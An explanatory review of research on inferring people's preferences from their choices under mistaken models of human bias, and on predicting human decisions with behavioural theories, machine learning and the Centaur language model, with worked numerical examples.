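Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs, can be more harmful. Biechy and colleagues prove that it can leave a person stuck with the worse option forever, because she keeps reinterpreting bad results as good ones. They also show that an observer can detect this bias by interfering.

For example, suppose a woman has had nine good lunches and one bad one at a café, and expects 90% of future lunches there to be good. The observer then arranges 20 bad lunches in a row. If she is unbiased, she counts nine good lunches out of 30, and her estimate falls to 30%. Suppose instead that she is biased, and recognises a bad lunch with a probability equal to the square of the failure rate she expects. She expects 10% of lunches to be bad, so this probability starts at 1%. If she counts every bad lunch she doesn't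 recognise as good, there is a 93% chance that she recognises none of the 20 and ends up expecting 97% of lunches to be good. The observer can then learn a lot from where she eats next.

Biechy and colleagues prove that enough spoiled results can make the error rate of such a test as low as the observer likes, provided the person was confident enough at the start. In the basic version she must keep choosing the same option, but they also describe a version that lets her choose freely. The test can fail for someone who misses half of her good lunches but recognises every bad one, because she reacts to bad lunches as an unbiased person would. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

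## What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

Every method for inferring what someone wants assumes something about how they plan, and people are too complicated for that assumption to be exactly true. An observer therefore needs to know how much an error in the assumption can distort the inferred goal.

In a blog post, Steinhardt and Evans show how easily a person's lack of information can be mistaken for a preference. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes he knew the opening hours will conclude that he wanted a walk. A man who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want a side effect, and each explanation implies a different preference. A program that records only keystrokes may infer that someone who keeps forgetting his passwords wants to reset them.

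Long-term plans cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the 100th. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal but wrongly expects her to take two days off is right on only 98%. An observer who chooses the model with more correct predictions will wrongly conclude that she enjoys the task, and will expect her to carry on with it even if a shortcut to the goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans accept that more detailed predictions might favour the right model, but records of behaviour are often too incomplete for this. For example, a website can record a student reading course notes every day but not the exam the student is preparing for.

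### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person compared. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

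In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a shopper who wants to save money sees packs at $5 and $6 and buys the one at $5. If the robot assumes she chose among packs at $2, $3, $4 and $5, she seems to have picked the most expensive.

Many such errors did little harm in Freedman and colleagues' simulations. The median loss was zero in every category of error, because the robot usually behaved as it would have with the correct list of options. Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from the correct list and the mistaken one, and if each error is as likely as its opposite. For example, wrongly adding an option must be as likely as wrongly leaving it out. The result therefore doesn't apply to a robot that always errs in the same direction.

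### Biases as changes to one equation

To compare many biases, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values each state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of state $s$ is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best action. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

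| Part changed | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | A softmax replaces it | Random errors |
| Probabilities $P$ | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities $P$ | Good outcomes seem likelier | Optimism |
| Reward $r$ | Large amounts shrink, losses count for more | Loss aversion |
| Sum of rewards | The best single moment replaces it | Neglect of duration |
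| Discounting | Later rewards count for less or not at all | Short-sightedness |

To model the illusion of control, for example, the planner raises each probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a car slips on ice 40% of the time, a driver with $n$ = 2 plans as if it slipped 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31% of the time.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards unknown to the observer, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible combinations. The environments were small enough for the observer to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the behaviour or the assumed model, not from approximation.

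An observer who treated every biased person as a softmax chooser did very badly, sometimes worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, suppose a woman looks only four steps ahead. A small reward is three steps away and a larger one is five steps away, so she always goes to the small one. The observer assumes she is a softmax chooser who goes to her preferred reward 95% of the time. After two trips, his probability that she prefers the larger reward falls from 50% to 0.3%. He would have done better to keep his prior, because she would have gone to the small reward whichever one she preferred.

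In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed softmax errors. For example, if he thinks the woman looks three steps ahead when she actually looks four, he still realises that she can't see the larger reward. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting steeply, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

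A simpler remedy is to keep the softmax rule but fit β to each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people. Fitting β instead of fixing it at 1 improved the inferred rewards for short-sighted people and for those who cared only about the most intense moment, but not for optimists. The best β for optimists varied more with the rewards they were pursuing, so a value fitted in one task was less useful in another.

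### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had this effect at one or more strengths, but many other strengths made inference harder.

A driving simulation shows how a bias, in this case short-sighted planning, can help reveal a person's preferences. A driver could have any of four sets of preferences, some of which gave more weight to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her preferences. One who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but if she cared a lot, she went off the road to overtake the car in front.

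The observer started by giving each set of preferences a probability of 25%. The observer still gave the true set about 25% after watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, but about 50% after watching the driver who planned three steps ahead. The last two figures are geometric means.

We can express this as the mutual information between the person's reward function θ and her policy $d(\theta)$:

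$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

$H(\theta)$ is the observer's uncertainty about her rewards before he knows her policy, and $H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$ is his uncertainty afterwards. If every possible θ leads to the same policy, the mutual information is zero.

Chan and colleagues prove that the amount a person's choices reveal about their preferences can be zero if the person is rational and as high as possible if they follow the softmax rule. Suppose an observer knows that a woman prefers tea to coffee, but not whether the difference in value is 1, 2 or 3. If she is rational, she always drinks tea, and he learns nothing about the size of the difference. If she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, she drinks tea 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the difference. After enough drinks he can tell which of the three it is, if he already knows β.

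Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. However, their study used only simulated people, and the benefit disappears if the robot's model of the bias is wrong.

### Does a small error stay small?

Simulations can only test biases that someone has thought of. Hong and colleagues therefore look for general limits on how much damage a small error can do, and they prove two theorems, one discouraging and one encouraging.

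The discouraging theorem concerns tasks in which a person chooses from a continuous range of actions. For any model the observer assumes and any data he has, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers. The observed actions can even be the ones that person was most likely to take.

For example, suppose the observer sees a woman drive at exactly 61.3 miles per hour, and his model makes this speed 20 times as likely from someone who likes driving fast as from someone who likes driving slowly. But slow drivers have a quirk the model leaves out, which makes them a thousand times as likely as the model predicts to choose a speed within a billionth of a mile per hour of 61.3. They would still choose such a speed less than once in a million trips, so the model describes them almost perfectly. With the quirk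 included, though, the woman's speed is 50 times as likely from a slow driver as from a fast one. If both types are equally common, the observer gives a 5% probability that she likes driving slowly, when the correct probability is 98%.

This problem depends on a quirk at exactly the observed speed, so rounding the speed to the nearest tenth would remove it. Hong and colleagues agree that such cases are unlikely in practice.

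The encouraging theorem rules them out with an extra condition. If it holds for both the assumed and the true model, then on average

$$E\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward parameter, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts, averaged over the situations they face. Halving $D$ halves the upper bound on the squared error.

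The condition is strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount that depends on $c$. The curve then has at most one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. This often seems reasonable. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her won't make her switch to vanilla.

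It can fail in simple situations, though. Suppose one road leads to a town where a woman can visit either a beach worth θ to her or a museum worth 10 − θ, and another road leads to a park worth 6. She goes to the town if θ is below 4 or above 6, and to the park if it is in between. Because she is likely to choose the town at both low and high values of θ, a small error in the model can move the observer's best guess between low and high. Hong and colleagues give an example with the same structure on a 3-by-3 grid.

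Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. If $D$ is 0.01, the upper bound on the expected squared error is 0.2 when $c$ is 0.1 but 20 when $c$ is 0.001.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The most realistic test used a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft, and the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. People allowed too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a neural network that imitated the players, the error in the inferred reward steadily shrank. However, they were moving directly towards the correct model. Someone who improves a model without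 knowing the correct one may fix one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it.

### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which mistakes in the assumed model leave the conclusions intact. A wrong β in the softmax model is one such mistake. If the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred reward is twice as large as it should be, but the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a wrong noise level. The ranking is correct only if the true β is the same for easy and hard choices, which it may not be.

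The softmax model also identifies the best policy for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. A model that assumes perfect choice doesn't allow for any mistakes. Suppose a man picks the best of three options half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, however much they differ in value. An observer using the softmax model will misjudge the differences but get the best option right. The woman who looks only four steps ahead doesn't meet the model's requirement, because her usual choice is not the best one.

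In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a wrong discount factor can cause harm, however close it is to the true one. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can have a reward of 900 now or 999 one step later. The later reward is worth 899.1 to her now, so she slightly prefers the immediate one. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 900, but assumes γ = 0.89, infers that the later reward is 899.1/0.89 ≈ 1,010. If he then learns her true γ but keeps the inferred rewards, he will choose the later reward for her, because 0.9 × 1,010 = 909. A similar problem arises when the observer is slightly wrong about where each action leads.

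Hong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, since they also prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a small divergence in behaviour. But the two teams measure error in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the reward parameters, and an error of 11 is small beside 999. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. The woman loses only 0.9 by waiting, but that is the whole amount that depended on her choice.

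Skalse and Abate object to using the plain distance between reward functions because rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but can express the same preferences, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but express opposite ones. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

Their measure can exaggerate the danger. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.004 more than coffee drinks tea 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference drinks it 49.9% of the time. A tiny error about behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which counts as a serious mistake under their measure. The reversal is serious if the person cares a lot and chooses carelessly, but it hardly matters if the person is almost indifferent. Their theorems also require a guarantee that holds for every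 possible reward function, and they acknowledge that ruling some out in advance might avoid the worst cases.

### Averaging over several models

An observer who isn't sure how a person plans can keep several models of her planning and weigh them by Bayes' rule. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, because waiting only delays the reward. After six days without progress, an observer who allows only for random softmax errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, he attributes the whole episode to noise, and his estimate of how much she cares ends only slightly above where it started. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

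Suppose someone who doesn't care about the paper puts it off on 90% of days. Someone who cares puts it off on 30% of days if she only makes random errors and on 85% if she is a procrastinator. An observer starts with even odds that Alice cares, then sees her put the paper off for six days. If he ignores procrastination, he now gives a probability of only 0.1% that she cares. If he starts with a 50% chance that she is a procrastinator, the probability is 26%, and even with a 10% chance it is 7%.

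Averaging over models takes more computation, because the observer has to work out how each kind of planner would behave under every possible reward. It also protects him only against the biases he included. With enough data, he will usually settle on the model that predicts best, which was the wrong one in the case of the 99 boring days.

In some tasks, the data don't clearly favour a Bayesian model or a biased one. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) compared people who were learning which options paid best with two kinds of simulated learner, one using Bayes' rule and one with confirmation bias. Both fitted people's choices fairly well. After a penalty for complexity, the Bayesian model was best for most participants, but some participants may combine a bias with a learning rate that falls over time. An observer who ruled out either model early might misread them.

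### Preparing for the worst

Averaging requires a prior over models and rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do without one. They collect every reward function that fits what the observer knows, and choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from answering $x$ if $r$ is the true one.

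In one example, a simulated person drives along a three-lane road and values the objects she passes. The observer wants to know how much more she would enjoy always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but many reward functions fit the observer's six pieces of evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons, and they imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most current methods pick any reward function that fits, so their estimate could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

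The observer also learns how uncertain he is. Because the range includes zero, he can't yet say which way she would rather steer, and he may want to ask her more questions before acting. But the method treats far-fetched and plausible reward functions alike, which can make it very cautious. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also works for only some kinds of problem.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the set, and a wrong model of how the person plans can exclude it. The observer can reduce this risk by assuming only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount, or by including every reward function that fits the behaviour under at least one of several bias models. Either change makes the set larger and the guarantee weaker.

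### Assuming only that the person learns

Another way to avoid a wrong assumption is to make a weaker one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. It does not specify how she learns. If there is only one situation, the observer can predict that she will most value whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss from mistakes is then at most 1 more than hers.

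The drawback is that he learns only her favourite. If she always picks thrillers, she may dislike every other kind of film or like them all equally, and he can't tell which, however many of her choices he watches. So he doesn't know what to suggest when there are no thrillers left.

An observer can learn more if the listener follows the softmax rule with a known β and her own estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. He can then infer the differences in value from how often she chooses each option. For example, if an experienced listener with β = 1 plays jazz 60% of the time, pop 30% and folk 10%, the difference in value between jazz and folk is log(60/10) = 1.79.

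Her early choices distort this estimate less and less as the record grows. If she picked her first 100 songs at random, the observer would estimate the difference at about 1.54 after 1,000 songs and 1.76 after 10,000. The paper proves that his average error also shrinks this way for sequences of decisions, in the situations where she has tried every action. But this method again assumes the softmax rule, so it can mistake a lasting bias for a preference. If she avoids folk because of one bad concert and never learns otherwise, her estimates don't become accurate, and the proof no longer applies.

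## Prediction contests with models fitted to behaviour alone

Someone who wants to predict people's choices without inferring what they want can fit a behaviour-only model to their past choices. If models with psychological assumptions predict new choices better, those assumptions are useful for prediction, even if they aren't exactly true.

### How good can a prediction be?

Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two gambles, and a modeller knows nothing that separates them from the other 30%. The best forecast is a 0.7 probability that the next person chooses the first gamble. If we count the first gamble as 1 and the second as 0, the average squared error of this forecast is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No model with the same information can do better, and researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

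Fudenberg and colleagues use this limit to measure how complete a theory is:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a simple guess, $E_{\text{model}}$ the error of the theory, and $E_{\text{best}}$ the lowest achievable error. In the example, always guessing 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and a theory that predicts 0.6 has an error of 0.22. This reduction of 0.03 is small, but the largest possible reduction is 0.04, so the theory is 75% complete.

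Nobody knows the lowest achievable error in advance, but researchers can estimate it from the choices of many people facing the same problem. They can also compare a theory with a flexible machine-learning model trained on a large data set, an approach Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths discuss in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*. If the theory and the model miss the same pattern, the theory will seem more complete than it is.

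The lowest achievable error also depends on what the modeller knows. If older people prefer the first gamble and the modeller learns everyone's age, that error falls below 0.21. A theory that ignores age is then less complete than before, although its predictions haven't changed.

Another measure, the equivalent number of observations, expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. If individuals vary around the population's average with a variance of 0.15, the average of $n$ people has an expected squared error of 0.15/$n$. A model with a squared error of 0.01 is therefore as accurate as the average of 15 people facing the same choice.

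### A contest with few data

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on CPC18, an open contest to predict how often people choose each of two lotteries. In some problems people didn't know the probabilities, and they got feedback as they went along. Teams could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 others. Twenty teams submitted a model in time.

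The organisers supplied a psychological model called BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), which some of them had helped to develop. It assumes people are drawn to the option with the higher average payoff, but also to the one they are less likely to regret. For example, one option might always pay $10, while another pays $11 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. The first pays 10 cents more on average, but people are less likely to regret choosing the second because it usually pays more. BEAST also includes four weaker tendencies.

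The winning team gave a machine-learning program BEAST's predictions, along with features based on BEAST's separate mechanisms, such as which option is more likely to pay more. This model was worth 23.7 observations. The runner-up, which was based heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, was worth 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only entry without behavioural theory came 16th and was worth 15.2. Because this was a single entry with few problems to learn from, its result is weak evidence of what machine learning could do with more data.

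Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with better-known theories on 48 of the new problems, using only choices people made with known odds and before any feedback. The table shows how many observations each theory was worth, both by itself and when a machine-learning program used its predictions.

| Theory | By itself | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with choice noise | 7.2 | 7.6 |
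| Prospect theory without choice noise | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Decision by sampling assumes that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they remember. The priority heuristic compares gambles on one feature at a time, much like take-the-best. A version of prospect theory without choice noise made slightly less accurate predictions than those based on observing one person.

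Plonsky and colleagues conclude that theorists should reconsider whether people understand and believe the description of a gamble, an assumption that BEAST does not require. However, BEAST had some advantages. Its parameters were estimated from all 210 training problems, including choices after feedback, whereas the other theories used only the 182 problems with known odds. More than half of the contest's problems also came from an earlier contest in which BEAST had done well.

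In two data sets from earlier contests on games between people, the same combination of a theory and machine learning predicted new choices better than the psychological model it started from. In one of them, it also beat every model that had entered the contest.

### More than ten thousand problems

In 2021, Peterson and colleagues published a study using choices13k, a data set of choices that people made online in over 13,000 problems. They trained a series of neural networks that had to obey fewer and fewer theoretical assumptions. The simplest ones had to value a gamble with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ as

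$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\, u(x_i)$$

Under expected utility theory, $w(p)$ equals $p$ and the network can learn any utility function $u$. Under prospect theory, it can also learn the weights $w$. Less restricted networks could let the value of one gamble depend on the other, and the least restricted could learn any relationship between the two gambles and people's choices.

This method tests the assumptions of a theory instead of one formula, because the computer searches for the functions that make each theory predict best. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the older theories still left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The least restricted network predicted best, but Reichman and colleagues report that a version of prospect theory matched it if loss aversion and the decision weights could change with the pair of gambles.

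The ranking depends on the amount of data, as it did for take-the-best and regression. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained only on the small data set from the 2015 contest mostly learned its noise and couldn't predict other data sets.

Thomas and colleagues then tested whether models trained on one experiment could predict another. They used the 2015 contest, which took place in laboratories, and choices13k. The table shows each model's root-mean-square error, in percentage points, on problems it was not trained on.

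| Model | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 | 16 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| The same network with added noise | 12 | 12 |
| Network trained on online choices | 14 | 11 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then online choices | 12 | 10 |

Without added noise, each network predicted best in the setting it was trained on. The online choices were closer to 50:50 than the laboratory choices, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some online participants were guessing and that the rest chose less reliably than people in the laboratory. If 95% of attentive people take the better gamble but a fifth of participants guess, the overall share falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Adding noise of this kind accounted for more than half of the difference between the data sets.

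A network trained on data from a very large online experiment may partly reflect how inattentive the participants were. Critics raised a similar concern about Oprea's experiment with boxes of money.

The last two rows of the table show that starting from BEAST's predictions helped even when the network had thousands of online problems to learn from. Doing the same with a network of another design made no difference to online predictions and improved laboratory predictions only slightly.

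The published version of the contest paper, also called *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), gives stronger evidence that psychological theory can help with large data sets, at least when machine learning can correct its assumptions. On two large data sets, the contest's winning model predicted more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than people's choices in other settings did.

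*Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* describes a version of BEAST with parameters learned from data. It predicts about as well as deep neural networks, but its parameters keep their psychological meaning, so the model remains understandable.

### Centaur

Most models in this field cover one kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which contain 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything a participant saw and did, and the model learned to predict the participant's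 next response.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people left out of the training and on tasks that differed from the training data. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response a person actually made. (It is a geometric mean, calculated from the reported scores.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
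| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The specialised models came from the psychological literature and included prospect theory and several models of learning. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. The three-option task extended a two-option task from Centaur's training data, although that data also included similar tasks with more than three options. The training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

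However, the comparison gave Centaur an advantage. Each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person using their earlier choices. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, researchers usually fit these specialised models to each person separately. In the three-option task, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option experiment and did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

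People usually respond more slowly when several responses are about equally likely. Binz and colleagues therefore used each model's uncertainty about the next response to predict response times. Regressions based on Centaur explained 87% of the variance, compared with 77% for the specialised models and 75% for Llama. The regressions also accounted for average differences, for example between participants, so uncertainty alone explains less of the variance than these figures.

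### Turning a prediction into an explanation

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. One suggestion was that people count the good ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. This combines tallying with take-the-best.

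They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

$$\text{value} = \sigma V_{\text{take-the-best}} + (1-\sigma)V_{\text{tallying}}$$

Suppose the best of four experts likes only product A, the second and third like only product B, and the fourth likes neither. Tallying counts the experts who like each product, so A gets a value of 1 and B gets 2. The take-the-best part gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.75. Someone with σ = 0.9 puts 90% of the weight on the take-the-best values and 10% on the tallying values. That person values A at 1 and B at 0.875, and usually chooses A. The new model fitted people's choices as well as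 Centaur did, and we can see how it works.

Researchers may not always be able to turn an accurate model into a simple explanation. Suppose a woman buys a car if it has at least a certain number of the features she cares about. A computer can quickly find numerical weights that predict her decisions, but these weights may not show which features she counts. With 20 features there are about a million possible lists of features to check, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Reichman and colleagues point out that finding a rule of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A psychologist who has good reason to consider only a few features can still find the rule.

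### Does Centaur need to know the task?

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. They chose four tasks in which it had predicted people's behaviour especially well and changed the text in three ways.

1. They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw, chose and earned.
2. They replaced the instructions with a command always to press J.
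3. They removed everything except the participant's choices.

Centaur predicted less well after each change. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data.

The first two tests are weak evidence for this conclusion. A human reader could also work out much of a task from a record of what a participant saw, chose and earned. Nobody had told the participants to press J every time, so a good predictor should ignore that command once the record shows them pressing other keys.

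The third test, which is more informative, suggests that people repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and that on two tasks these habits predicted choices better than a specialised theory of the task. Centaur can therefore predict choices better than a theory without using any information about the problem people are solving. The result also suggests that the theories leave out habits, as does the softmax model of the person who keeps walking to work by route A.

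Another criticism is that an accurate prediction doesn't show that a model works as the mind does. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, studied the task with the spaceships and magic carpets. They found that other language models could predict people's choices about as well as Centaur without training on the task, if they could look up a description of the task. The same held for a comparison with brain scans, which Binz and colleagues had used as evidence that training made Centaur more like the human brain. These results don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate, and Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning the model into a theory of the mind as the next step.

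### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

In the tests above, Centaur was usually given a person's real choices up to the one it had to predict. A simulation is harder because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices.

Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often for 50 rounds, and then the second does. She plays the first for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays the second for the rest. A model that predicts she will repeat her previous choice gets 98 of her last 99 choices right. But if the model plays by itself, starting on the first machine, it never switches.

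Namazova and colleagues used a similar game in which the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played on its own it adapted less well to the change, and in some runs it never switched machines. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model rather than people, although people do switch after a few rounds.

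In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players must discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. When Centaur played by itself, it made many more mistakes than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. A specialised model with four parameters predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did.

The evidence from a third game is mixed. Players first make four choices as instructed, then either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six left, since they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that simulated players earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and had a similar tendency to try the less familiar machine. Namazova and colleagues measured how often players chose the better machine, and found that Centaur's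 play did not change with the number of remaining choices as people's did. The two results are compatible, because similar earnings don't show that a simulated player explores for the same reasons as a person.

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people. A new experiment has no human choices for the model to continue from, so these failures matter more for that use than Centaur's success at predicting the next choice.

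### When the environment changes

Even a perfect record of behaviour may not reveal what someone would do in a different environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an AI system that always picks the action it expects to work best. They assume the system knows exactly how well each action works in the environment where we observe it.

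In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty percent of patients have good blood pressure. For them, A always works and B works half the time. For the other 60%, each treatment works a third of the time. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Which treatment will the AI choose?

A seems the obvious answer. But patients with naturally good blood pressure may be fitter or healthier in other ways, so the treatments may work differently for people whose blood pressure is good only because of the drug. If $z$ means good blood pressure and $y$ means that the treatment works, the data on treatment $d$ imply only that

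$$P_d(z,y) \le P_d(y \mid do(z)) \le P_d(z,y) + 1 - P_d(z)$$

where $do(z)$ means that the drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The lower limit assumes that the treatment fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug has changed, and the upper limit assumes that it works for all of them. For A the limits are 40% and 100%, and for B they are 20% and 80%. The AI might expect A to work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, or A for 40% and B for 80%. Both sets of beliefs fit everything we have seen it do, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

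If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, we could tell that the AI would choose A, because A would work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 45% + 10% = 55%. We can therefore predict behaviour in the new environment more confidently if its conditions were already common in the old one.

The proof concerns AI systems, but the same problem applies to a person who acts on beliefs about causes and effects. She is harder to predict because her beliefs may be wrong even about the familiar environment, and she may not choose what she believes is best.

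This limit remains despite Centaur's success with new stories and tasks. Replacing spaceships with magic carpets changes the words but not the links between actions and rewards.

### Knowing how many without knowing why

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Suppose it correctly predicts that 70% of drivers will take the motorway tomorrow. The forecast would be the same whether each driver takes it on 70% of days, or 70% of drivers always take it and the rest never do.

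If driver $i$ takes the motorway with probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $p$, the total variance divides into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

The first part is variation between drivers and the second is variation within each driver. The total is 0.21 whenever $p$ is 0.7. All of it is within drivers if every driver takes the motorway on 70% of days, and all of it is between drivers if 70% of them always take it and the rest never do. If half the drivers take it on 90% of days and the other half on 50%, then 0.04 is between drivers and 0.17 is within them.

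Watching the same drivers for several days would distinguish these cases and also raise the noise ceiling. If each driver always takes the same road, a modeller who knows yesterday's choices can predict today's perfectly.

Repeated choices still don't explain why the drivers differ. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's simulated players, like real people, learn in various ways. But the training data contain little information about each participant's age, personality or circumstances, so the model can learn little about why people differ.

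A sign with current travel times might persuade drivers who don't know that the motorway is faster to take it, but probably not those who love the view from the back road. A model fitted only to earlier trips can't predict the sign's effect.
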